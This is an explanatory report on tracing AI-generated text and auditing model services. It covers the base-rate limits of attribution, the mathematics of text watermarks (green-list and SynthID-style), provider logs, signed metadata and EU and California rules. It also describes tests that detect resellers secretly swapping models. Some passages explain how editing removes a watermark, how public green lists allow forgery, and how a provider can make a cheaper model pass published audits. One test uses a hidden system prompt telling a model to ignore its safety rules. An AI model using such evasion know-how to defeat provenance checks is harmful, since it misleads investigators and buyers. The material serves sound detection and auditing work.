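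It is even less reliable to infer that a model did not learn from Claude because it does not sound like Claude. A developer may use a teacher model only for programming or mathematics, so the student can learn a great deal while its prose stays nearly unchanged. This could be why Qwen3.6 still read like a Qwen model.

Distillation could lead someone tracing a harmful text to blame the wrong company, because three of the best attributors would label nearly everything Kimi K3 writes as Anthropic's. Having samples from K3 would probably reduce that risk, since Modarres and colleagues could tell distilled students from their teachers when they had text from both.

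## Can attribution support provenance tracking?

Provenance tracking means finding out where a text came from. Most attribution experiments give each candidate a similar number of texts, but on a real platform the target model may have written only one post in a thousand. Even an accurate attributor can therefore be wrong about most of the posts it attributes to that model.

### A million posts

Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1,000 come from the model it is looking for. Its attributor correctly flags 98% of that model's posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 980 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so fewer than 9% of the flags are correct.

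The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.011%, or one post in 9,200, for 90% of flags to be correct. The platform could instead require a second attributor to agree. If the two had the same error rates and erred independently, about 960 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. But attributors that read the same words tend to make the same mistakes, as three frontier models did when they attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude.

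Attribution is much more useful to someone who already has a lead. If investigators suspect a few accounts with 300 posts in total, 100 of which the model wrote, the same attributor flags 98 posts correctly and two wrongly.

The 1% is uncertain because it depends on who wrote the other posts. As the number of models grows, some of those posts will come from models that nobody tested the attributor on. Suppose that 10,000 of the million posts come from an unlisted model that writes so much like the one sought that the attributor flags 89% of them. That is the lowest rate at which those three frontier models mistook Kimi K3 for Claude. This adds 8,900 wrong flags, and the share of flags that are correct falls to 5%.

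Paraphrasing and stripping a text also remove some of the evidence, so the attributor would catch fewer than 980. Mixed authorship is a different problem, because no single model is the right answer if a person drafts a post, Claude rewrites half of it and GPT shortens the result. An investigator could attribute each passage separately, but shorter passages contain less evidence and lead to more errors.

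### What a court or platform needs beyond a score

A platform that only wants to label posts can tolerate more mistakes than one that closes accounts, and a court should tolerate fewer still. In each case, the score needs an error rate measured on texts of similar length, genre and degree of editing. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision, US federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it errs. For language models, a measured error rate goes out of date quickly, as ATLAS's drop in accuracy on later versions showed.

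The other side in a court case would also want to repeat the analysis. This is easy with a table of word frequencies but harder with a frontier model, which runs on its developer's servers and can be changed or withdrawn. Even a correct attribution only identifies the model. Millions of people use Claude, so showing that Claude wrote a text does not show who requested or published it. That takes other evidence, such as account records.

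### A watermark step by step

Watermarks avoid some of the problems of attribution by natural style. The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the software normally converts straight into a probability. The scheme adds a few operations:

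1. Turn the previous token into a number with a hash function, and use that number to start a random number generator.

2. Use the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.

3. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.

4. Convert the logits into probabilities and draw the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token's probability grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to each red one. If a green and a red word are equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word has a 99% chance and a green word has the remaining 1%, the red word's chance only falls to 93%. The scheme therefore has its largest effect when no single word is much more likely than the others.

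The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can reconstruct the green list at each position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists picks a green token with probability γ, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. If the text contains g, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens in a text without the watermark is 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07. A text with 128 green tokens has z = 28/7.07, or about 4. About three in 100,000 texts without the watermark have a z above 4.

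Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme with δ = 2 on about 500 news-style texts, each 200 tokens long, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small base model. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. If these rates held for the million posts, the platform would find 984 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag about 30 others, so 97% of its flags would be correct.

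This false-positive rate does not depend on how well other models write, because it follows from the random division of the vocabulary. A new model with an unfamiliar style, or one that writes exactly like a person, is no more likely to choose green tokens than any other writer. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name adds a green token each time, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

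An editor has to change much of a text to remove the watermark. In a version that forbids red tokens entirely, a text of 1,000 tokens is all green. If someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens so that each change turns both that token and the next one red, 600 green tokens remain and the z-score is 6.3, still far above the threshold. The softer version starts with fewer green tokens, so its margin above the threshold is smaller. If the lists are public, anyone could also forge the watermark by composing a text from green words.

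### SynthID-Text

The green-list scheme changes how often the model uses each word in a given context. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, instead changes the source of the randomness used to choose each token. The software draws candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, then holds a tournament between them. In the simplest version, there are two candidates. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a pseudo-random value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the candidate with the higher value and breaks ties at random. Fuller versions have more candidates and more rounds, with new values in each round.

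Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather in which the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". The table shows a single round, assuming the model considers the two words equally likely.

| Values of "overcast" and "grey" | Chance of choosing "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word has the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 75% | 75% |
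| 0 and 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 62.5% |

If "overcast" and "grey" have different values, the word with the higher value loses only if the software draws the other word twice. Across all four cases, "overcast" appears as often as it would have without a watermark. But someone with the key will find that 62.5% of the chosen words have the value 1, compared with 50% in other text. Over 200 such choices, that comes to 125 instead of 100, a z-score of about 3.5. More rounds provide more values to count.

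Google DeepMind tested whether the watermark affected quality by using it for part of Gemini's traffic. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that Google now puts SynthID watermarks into most of its AI-generated text.

Claude uses a version of the same method with its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if the user changes sampling settings such as the temperature. The mark contains no information about the user or the conversation, and it cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited someone else's. Text without a mark may still have come from Claude, since it may be too short or may predate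 the model's watermark.

OpenAI has its own system, textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that API customers elsewhere can opt in. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the system caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. At those rates, a search of the million posts would flag 800 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. If a quarter of the words in the marked posts were changed, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the wrong flags but miss more of the marked posts. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology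 with significant limitations.

### When there is no room for a watermark

A watermark can only work where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic notes that the only correct next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica", so the watermark has nothing to act on. Computer code often has to be exact, so it carries less of a mark than most prose, although its comments leave some freedom. If Claude only corrects the grammar of someone's essay, only those few corrections can carry the mark.

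Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this freedom by spike entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

S = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ)

where m is a constant that depends on the watermark's settings. S is lowest when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is about 0.76, and a text of T tokens with an average spike entropy of S contains at least 0.88 × T × S green tokens on average. The table applies this bound to 200 tokens.

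| Average spike entropy | Expected green tokens, at least | z at that number | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.807 (the OPT texts) | 142 | 6.0 | 90 |
| 0.70 | 123 | 3.3 | 295 |
| 0.568 (fully predictable) | 100 | 0 | no length is enough |

Most of the OPT texts that the detector missed were unusually predictable, and typically the model was reproducing memorised text. The detector caught every text in the three-quarters with the highest spike entropy.

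The same limit applies to SynthID-Text. In a single round with two candidates, the tournament raises the expected value of the chosen word by a quarter of the probability that two draws from the model differ. When two words are equally likely, the draws differ half the time, so the expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.625, as in the weather example. When one word has a 99% probability, the draws differ only about 2% of the time, and the expected value rises to just 0.505.

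More capable models could leave less room for a watermark in two ways. First, they may put more probability on the right answer to a factual question. A weak model might split its probability 60 to 40 between two answers, while a strong model that puts 99% on the right one leaves almost no room. This does not apply to a short story, where many continuations are equally good. Second, post-training may narrow a model's choices even where many answers would do. When Bruckner repeatedly asked for a random number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, which left no room for a watermark, whereas GPT-4o's answers varied enough to leave some. Gude and colleagues' finding that newer instruction-trained models have less varied vocabulary and grammar is consistent with this narrowing.

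If post-training does narrow models' writing, it can make their natural fingerprints easier to recognise while giving a watermark fewer choices to work with.

The detection rates reported for the green-list and OpenAI watermarks don't show whether more capable models are harder to attribute, because the watermarks differ as well as the models. The green-list detector caught 98.4% of OPT-1.3B's texts with almost no false positives, while OpenAI's catches about 80% of passages of the same length from far more capable models, at a much looser threshold. But the green-list test favoured some words strongly enough to be visible in the text, and a company with paying customers has reason to accept a weaker signal to keep its text unchanged. A fair test would apply one scheme, with the same settings and prompts, to a base model and the assistant built from it, and then to several generations of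 assistants.

### Provider logs and signed metadata

A provider can also keep a record of everything its model writes and search it when someone asks about a text. The simplest log stores a hash of each answer, but changing one comma produces a different hash. A log that tolerates small edits stores a hash of every run of, say, eight consecutive words. A 300-word answer contains 293 such runs. If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, each run survives with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so around 29 still match. Two people writing independently are very unlikely to share 29 runs unless both quote the same text. A full paraphrase could remove every match, and the provider would then have to compare meanings, which produces more accidental matches.

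Unlike a watermark, a log works for predictable text and does not affect how the model chooses words. It can also record the time of the request and the account that made it, which a court would most want to know. But it doesn't prove who composed the text. A user can paste in a stranger's article and ask the model to repeat it, and the log will contain the article as the model's output. An investigator should therefore check whether the text appeared anywhere before the date in the log.

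The main drawbacks are that a log stores private conversations and that outsiders have to trust the provider to search it honestly. A log also covers only one provider's service, so an investigator who doesn't know the source would have to ask every provider.

Signed metadata is much stronger evidence when it survives. The software computes a short digest of a file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Claude attaches signed metadata to PNG, JPG and SVG files under C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use. Forging a signature requires the private key, so accidental matches are not a practical concern. But the metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a document into a social media post or takes a screenshot of a picture.

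### Models that anyone can run

Watermarks and logs depend on whoever runs the model. A company that keeps its weights private controls the software that samples each token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step, and the developer has no log of what the model writes. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a fast-moving contest between vendors introducing watermarks and open-source developers.

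A developer could instead train the model so that its weights make marked tokens more likely. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking suggested this for open-weight models, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). But anyone with the weights can train them further, which may weaken the mark. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger open-weight requirements in the second draft, but the final code softened its requirements for model-level marking, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

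Natural style therefore matters most for open-weight models. It is also easier to use with these models, because investigators can run them, generate as many samples as they like and compute the exact probability of each token, as Radvand and colleagues did. Private modifications of open models are hard to attribute because investigators have neither a watermark nor samples.

### What the law requires

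Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, its only extension of an Article 50 deadline, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

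The European Commission's accompanying *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but the duty is binding. According to the Commission, companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or Zhipu.

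The code calls for a watermark in free-form text only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so many social media posts fall below the threshold. It generally calls for two layers of marking, but one is enough for free-form text because such text cannot carry metadata. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the first draft let providers rely on logs where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable. In the final code, logging is an optional extra.

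None of this requires a provider to name the model. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) writes that the duty concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that providers need not record a full history of its origins. According to the law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the code only recommends that metadata include the system name, provider name and model version. In practice, a watermark usually points to a provider anyway, because each detector looks for the mark made with its own key.

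The guidelines cover mixed human and AI content but exempt standard editing, such as correcting grammar. They treat AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, although Anthropic watermarks Claude's translations. They also exempt computer code, including comments integral to it, so someone tracing a malicious program may have to rely on its natural style alone. Bisztray, Guo and their colleagues found strong fingerprints in code.

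Someone with a text of unknown origin doesn't know whose detector to use. Running every detector would multiply the false positives. If ten detectors each had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, 9.6% of human texts would trigger at least one of them. The code requires watermark detectors to work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that indicates the right detector. It also restricts access to less reliable tools, including watermark detectors for free-form text, to specialists. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some companies. Restricting access makes it harder for someone to edit a text repeatedly until the mark disappears, but a teacher or an ordinary reader may be unable to check a text.

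California's AI Transparency Act requires more detailed disclosures than the EU does, but it does not cover text. The state legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives, as far as is feasible, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

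## Can users detect that a service has secretly swapped the model?

Checking a service is easier than tracing a text of unknown origin. The buyer already knows which model the service claims to run and only has to test whether the answers come from it. The buyer also chooses the prompts, can send the same one hundreds of times, and can often get reference answers from the developer's own service or, for an open-weight model, from a copy on a trusted machine. Repeating a prompt can make the test much more accurate. In the earlier example of two models that open their answers with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Yes" at different rates, no method could identify the model from a single opening more than 60% of the time, but someone who knew both sets of rates could identify it from a hundred openings more than 99% of the time.

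The buyer still sees only the model's text output. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, note that methods with access to a model's weights recognise copies almost perfectly, while methods that use only its outputs are less reliable. They argue that a network's layers compress information about the weights before it reaches the output. Their method, ZeroPrint, is designed to recover some of that information by replacing words in a prompt with synonyms and measuring how the answers change.

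### Why a provider might swap models

Suppose a reseller charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs it $9, and could serve a weaker model for $1. Its profit per million tokens is $1 with the real model and $9 with the weaker one. Swapping only one request in five still raises its average profit to $2.60, and buyers are much less likely to notice than if it swapped every request.

People use such resellers because the leading models are expensive or unavailable in some countries. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers known as shadow APIs. These services sell access through their own accounts and show the buyer a model name and a price, but do not document where they send requests.

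A service may differ from the original model for reasons other than fraud, though. According to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), a company that hosts an open-weight model may quantise it (store its weights with less precision) to save money, add a watermark, or implement the sampling settings incorrectly. It may do any of these without telling its users.

### Questions that reveal a model

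Asking a model for its name is a poor test. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Qwen2 7B named DeepMind and that the Korean model SOLAR answered "GPT-3". Models pick up such answers by training on other models' outputs, and an operator can also supply a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's question. Even wrong answers can help tell models apart, though. For example, Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi".

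LLMmap therefore combines eight questions, which Pasquini and colleagues selected from a pool of about fifty. The pool included questions about who created the model, requests a model should refuse, moral questions and sentences that mix languages. An encoder turns each question and answer into embeddings, and a small network uses all eight pairs to identify the model. To prepare LLMmap for unfamiliar services, the researchers collected answers from each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and other instructions, then tested it on new combinations.

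LLMmap correctly identified which of 42 model versions it was querying 95.3% of the time with eight questions, and 90% of the time with only the first three. Its accuracy was lowest on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version. When the researchers left a model out of the network's training and only added samples from it to a database later, accuracy averaged 81%.

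Closely related models are harder to tell apart when the exact model is not in the database of known models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to try to identify the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five and in the top three for eleven. It was not designed for this task, but a provider could easily serve a modified model that no database contains.

### Comparing two sets of answers

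Model Equality Testing avoids the need for a list. It collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, then asks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Gao and colleagues measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt, it is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference P, z and z′ are two from the service Q, E is the average over random draws, and k measures how similar two answers are. If both run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

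Gao and colleagues got the best results when k simply counted the positions where two answers have the same token. In the earlier example of two models with different openings, if we compare only the first word, two answers from A match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, two from B with probability 0.34, and one from each with probability 0.32. The MMD is 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.08.

Comparing answers position by position can miss differences in how models combine words. Suppose one model answers "red rose" or "blue sky" with equal probability, and another answers "red sky" or "blue rose" with equal probability. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer. Real models are unlikely to differ in a way that leaves these frequencies exactly equal.

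Samples from identical models also differ by chance, so the test needs a threshold. One way to set it is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the MMD after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the test flags the service. An honest service then has about a 5% chance of being flagged. The test's power is its chance of flagging a service whose model differs.

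In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of open models, using an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each of the two models being compared. Power was much lower when the altered version stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, a mild change that many providers make. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

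Complete swaps were easier to catch. Among thirteen models, the test detected swaps 100% of the time, except those within the Llama family. It caught a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, and one between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time. The test compared characters instead of tokens because different models divide text into different tokens. This made it weaker, but a buyer who receives only plain text also has to compare characters.

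Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights as genuine and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. The test flagged eleven endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which could indicate either a different model or different sampling settings. When several of its answers continued a book listing, they all gave the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's version was less random, which sampling settings alone could cause. Together AI passed every test. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded the company and say it did not see the results before publication.

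Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the method less effective. When they used it to look for quantised copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also found large MMD values between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider such as Together AI, because different serving software can change the output. They concluded that users cannot fully trust such tests. The gap between this result and the median of 77.4% suggests that power depends heavily on the models, prompts and number of samples. An auditor should therefore measure power for the model being tested before relying on a passed test.

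The same distance can compare behaviour other than wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools a model chooses when it works as an agent.

### Ranking each answer against the real model

An auditor who can run the real model has more evidence than text alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once.

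1. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model.

2. Score every answer, including the service's. At each token, the local copy ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' ranks, so an answer full of surprising words scores high.

3. Find the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. This gives one number r between 0 and 1 for each prompt.

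4. Check whether the 100 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the real model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A different model's answers tend to bunch up, for example because the local copy finds them unusually surprising. The test measures this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For n prompts, with the numbers sorted from smallest to largest, it is

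ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

With four prompts, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum test statistic, 0.02. Values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 give 0.78. An honest service would exceed roughly 0.45 one time in twenty, so the test would flag the second set.

Zhu and colleagues replaced a share of the answers with those of a quantised copy, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the power measured at each share. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a test that only raised false alarms would score 0.05. They limited the MMD test to the same 100 calls to the service.

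| Copy served in place of the original | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Mistral or Gemma. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

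On live services, the two tests mostly gave similar results. Their results differed for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged every time and the rank test flagged 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's flag rate fell to 21%.

The rank test's main limitation is that it needs a local copy of the model with access to its token probabilities, so it works only for open-weight models and not for GPT or Claude. The local copy must also generate 10,000 answers for each audit, although this takes little compute for models of this size.

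### Swaps on only some requests

A provider that swaps the model on a fraction q of requests produces a mixture. If P is the real model and S the substitute, the service's distribution is

Q = (1 − q)P + qS

so Q − P = q(S − P). Every difference in probability shrinks by a factor of q, and the MMD, which adds up products of such differences, shrinks by q². In the example with the openings, it falls from 0.08 for a full swap to 0.005 when the provider swaps a quarter of the requests. The number of samples needed for the same power grows by about 1/q², which is 16 times for a quarter and 25 times for a fifth. The reseller in the earlier example could therefore more than double its profit while making an audit 25 times as expensive.

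The rank test's score of 0.39 for the 4-bit Gemma in the table is what a test would get if it caught every swap of more than 61% of requests and none below that. The rank test's actual detection rate rises more gradually with the share of requests swapped, but a provider that served the quantised copy for only a small share of requests would probably pass.

An auditor can reduce the cost by asking questions with very short answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to choose from a few letters, numbers or colours, much as Bruckner did. They use five such questions and 250 requests in total, and compare the answers with stored ones from the developer's own service. Each question yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services behave identically. The Cauchy combination test merges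 them:

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan( (½ − pⱼ)π ), with an overall p-value of about ½ − arctan(T)/π

Here J is the number of questions. Suppose four questions show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001. Then T is about 64 and the overall p-value is 0.005, so one question is enough to flag the service even when the others cannot separate the two models.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible swaps among sixteen models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report high detection rates. Some of the swaps were between models in the same family. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. However, small changes to the settings could also make the test flag a service that was running the right model, and some models were more sensitive to these changes than others.

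Miao and colleagues' method can also estimate what share of requests a provider swaps. Suppose the real model picks "7" 60% of the time, the substitute picks it 20% of the time and the service picks it 50% of the time. The best estimate is that the provider swaps (60 − 50)/(60 − 20), or a quarter, of the requests. With 100 answers, the 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, which gives the estimated share a standard error of 12.5 points. Halving that error takes 400 answers. The estimate assumes that the provider swaps the same share of every kind of request and that the auditor has samples from the substitute. They tested it only in simulations built from stored answers.

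### Questions that adapt to the service

Many buyers use a finished product, such as a medical or shopping assistant, whose hidden instructions shape every answer. A fixed set of questions may then be off topic, and reference answers collected without those instructions may not match the product's. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) uses the service's own answers to guide the comparison.

AdaptPrint uses an auxiliary model to write a question that fits the service's subject, and the service answers it. It then compares the service with every candidate model in three ways. First, the candidate answers the same question. Second, it receives part of the service's answer and continues it from three different points. Third, the auxiliary model writes a follow-up question, which both the service and the candidate answer with the earlier exchange as context. The similarity score gives equal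 weight to meaning, measured by embeddings, and to shared word sequences. AdaptPrint names the candidate with the highest total.

The second and third comparisons rely on the idea that a long passage by the real model influences a candidate's output more than the hidden instructions do. If the candidate is the same model, it should therefore continue the passage much as the service did.

Li and colleagues tested twelve models under eighteen system prompts, with 27 candidates. They identified the right model between 56% and 66% of the time with one starting question, and 80.6% of the time with three. Each starting question takes two queries to the service and five to every candidate, so three questions take six queries to the service and 405 to the candidates. The average cost was about $0.044.

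In the same test, with reference answers drawn from a single general system prompt, LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time, ZeroPrint 48.1% and Model Equality Testing 7.5%. When the references covered the other system prompts and there were only twelve candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4% and ZeroPrint 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. Model Equality Testing's low score is weak evidence of how well it can check a claim, because Gao and colleagues did not design it to choose among many models. Someone who buys direct access to a model and can write the system prompt would also face easier conditions than these.

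AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose answers were so long that they seemed to share little with any other text. It traced two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to their parent in eight of twelve trials. It assumes that a single model answers throughout, so it is less reliable when a service switches between models. Li and colleagues did not test whether it can recognise quantised copies.

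An accuracy of 80.6% is useful for deciding which services to investigate but too low to support an accusation, since it would wrongly flag nearly one in five honest services.

The error rates of all these tests are for providers that are not trying to defeat them. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a determined provider can make a cheaper model pass published tests.

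### What an audit of shadow APIs found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues released their audit in March 2026 and later revised it. They began with the code that accompanied papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an online service, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was revised.

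Researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and tested the 24 endpoints between September and December 2025. LLMmap matched eleven of the endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. It matched another three to the right model, but at an unusually large distance.

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | 2 |
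| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Only the first four rows look like the expected fraud, in which a buyer pays for a better model than the one that answers. In the last three, LLMmap's match is a newer or stronger model than the one ordered. A provider has little reason to serve GPT-5 to someone who ordered GPT-5 mini, so LLMmap may have confused two related models. There is a more plausible motive for the Gemini mismatches, since one service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

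The researchers measured LLMmap's errors on six endpoints of their own, three unswapped and three with a known swap. LLMmap wrongly flagged the unswapped endpoints 3% of the time and missed the swaps 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. But none of the unswapped endpoints ran GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 mini, so these figures don't measure how often LLMmap confuses those models with their larger versions.

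Even a clear mismatch with the advertised model may not reveal which model replaced it. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two GPT-5 endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4 9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues note that an open model with nine billion parameters would be expected to score much lower. The answers may have come from a model that was not on LLMmap's list, in which case GLM-4 9B was only the closest match available.

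The largest drop in quality occurred in a model whose fingerprint matched the one advertised. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly. The versions from all three services answered about 37% correctly, and they also scored 40 to 43 percentage points below Google's on a legal test. LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but turned off or reduced the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money without changing its style.

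These three endpoints all passed Model Equality Testing on the mathematics problems but failed it on two sets of harmful requests, so buyers should test a service on the kind of work they will use it for. Price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. A match with another specific model supports the conclusion that the provider swapped the model, but does not prove it. They call such a case a "deceptive model claim", meaning a conflict between the label and the evidence, whatever the operator intended. They do not extend the results to the other 14 services. A service that passes can still change models the next day, so they advise researchers to repeat a few test questions daily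 or every few thousand requests.

### Is a near-equal substitute harder to catch?

A near-equal substitute is much harder to catch with a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o mini, on its own. It scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, while GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and 14.4%. To detect these gaps 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would need about 13,700 independent science questions for each model, but only about 100 mathematics problems. Fewer mathematics problems are needed because the two models differ more in ability at that level of difficulty.

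Tests that compare wording work better when the two models come from different families. Gao and colleagues found that models from one family write more alike than models of the same size from different families. Their test missed a quarter of the swaps between Llama 3.1 70B and the clearly weaker Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the swaps between models from different families. A rival company's model of equal ability would therefore probably be easy to catch by its wording, as the high accuracy for pairs of assistants in earlier experiments also suggests. A weaker model from the same family might pass that test but do badly on a hard benchmark.

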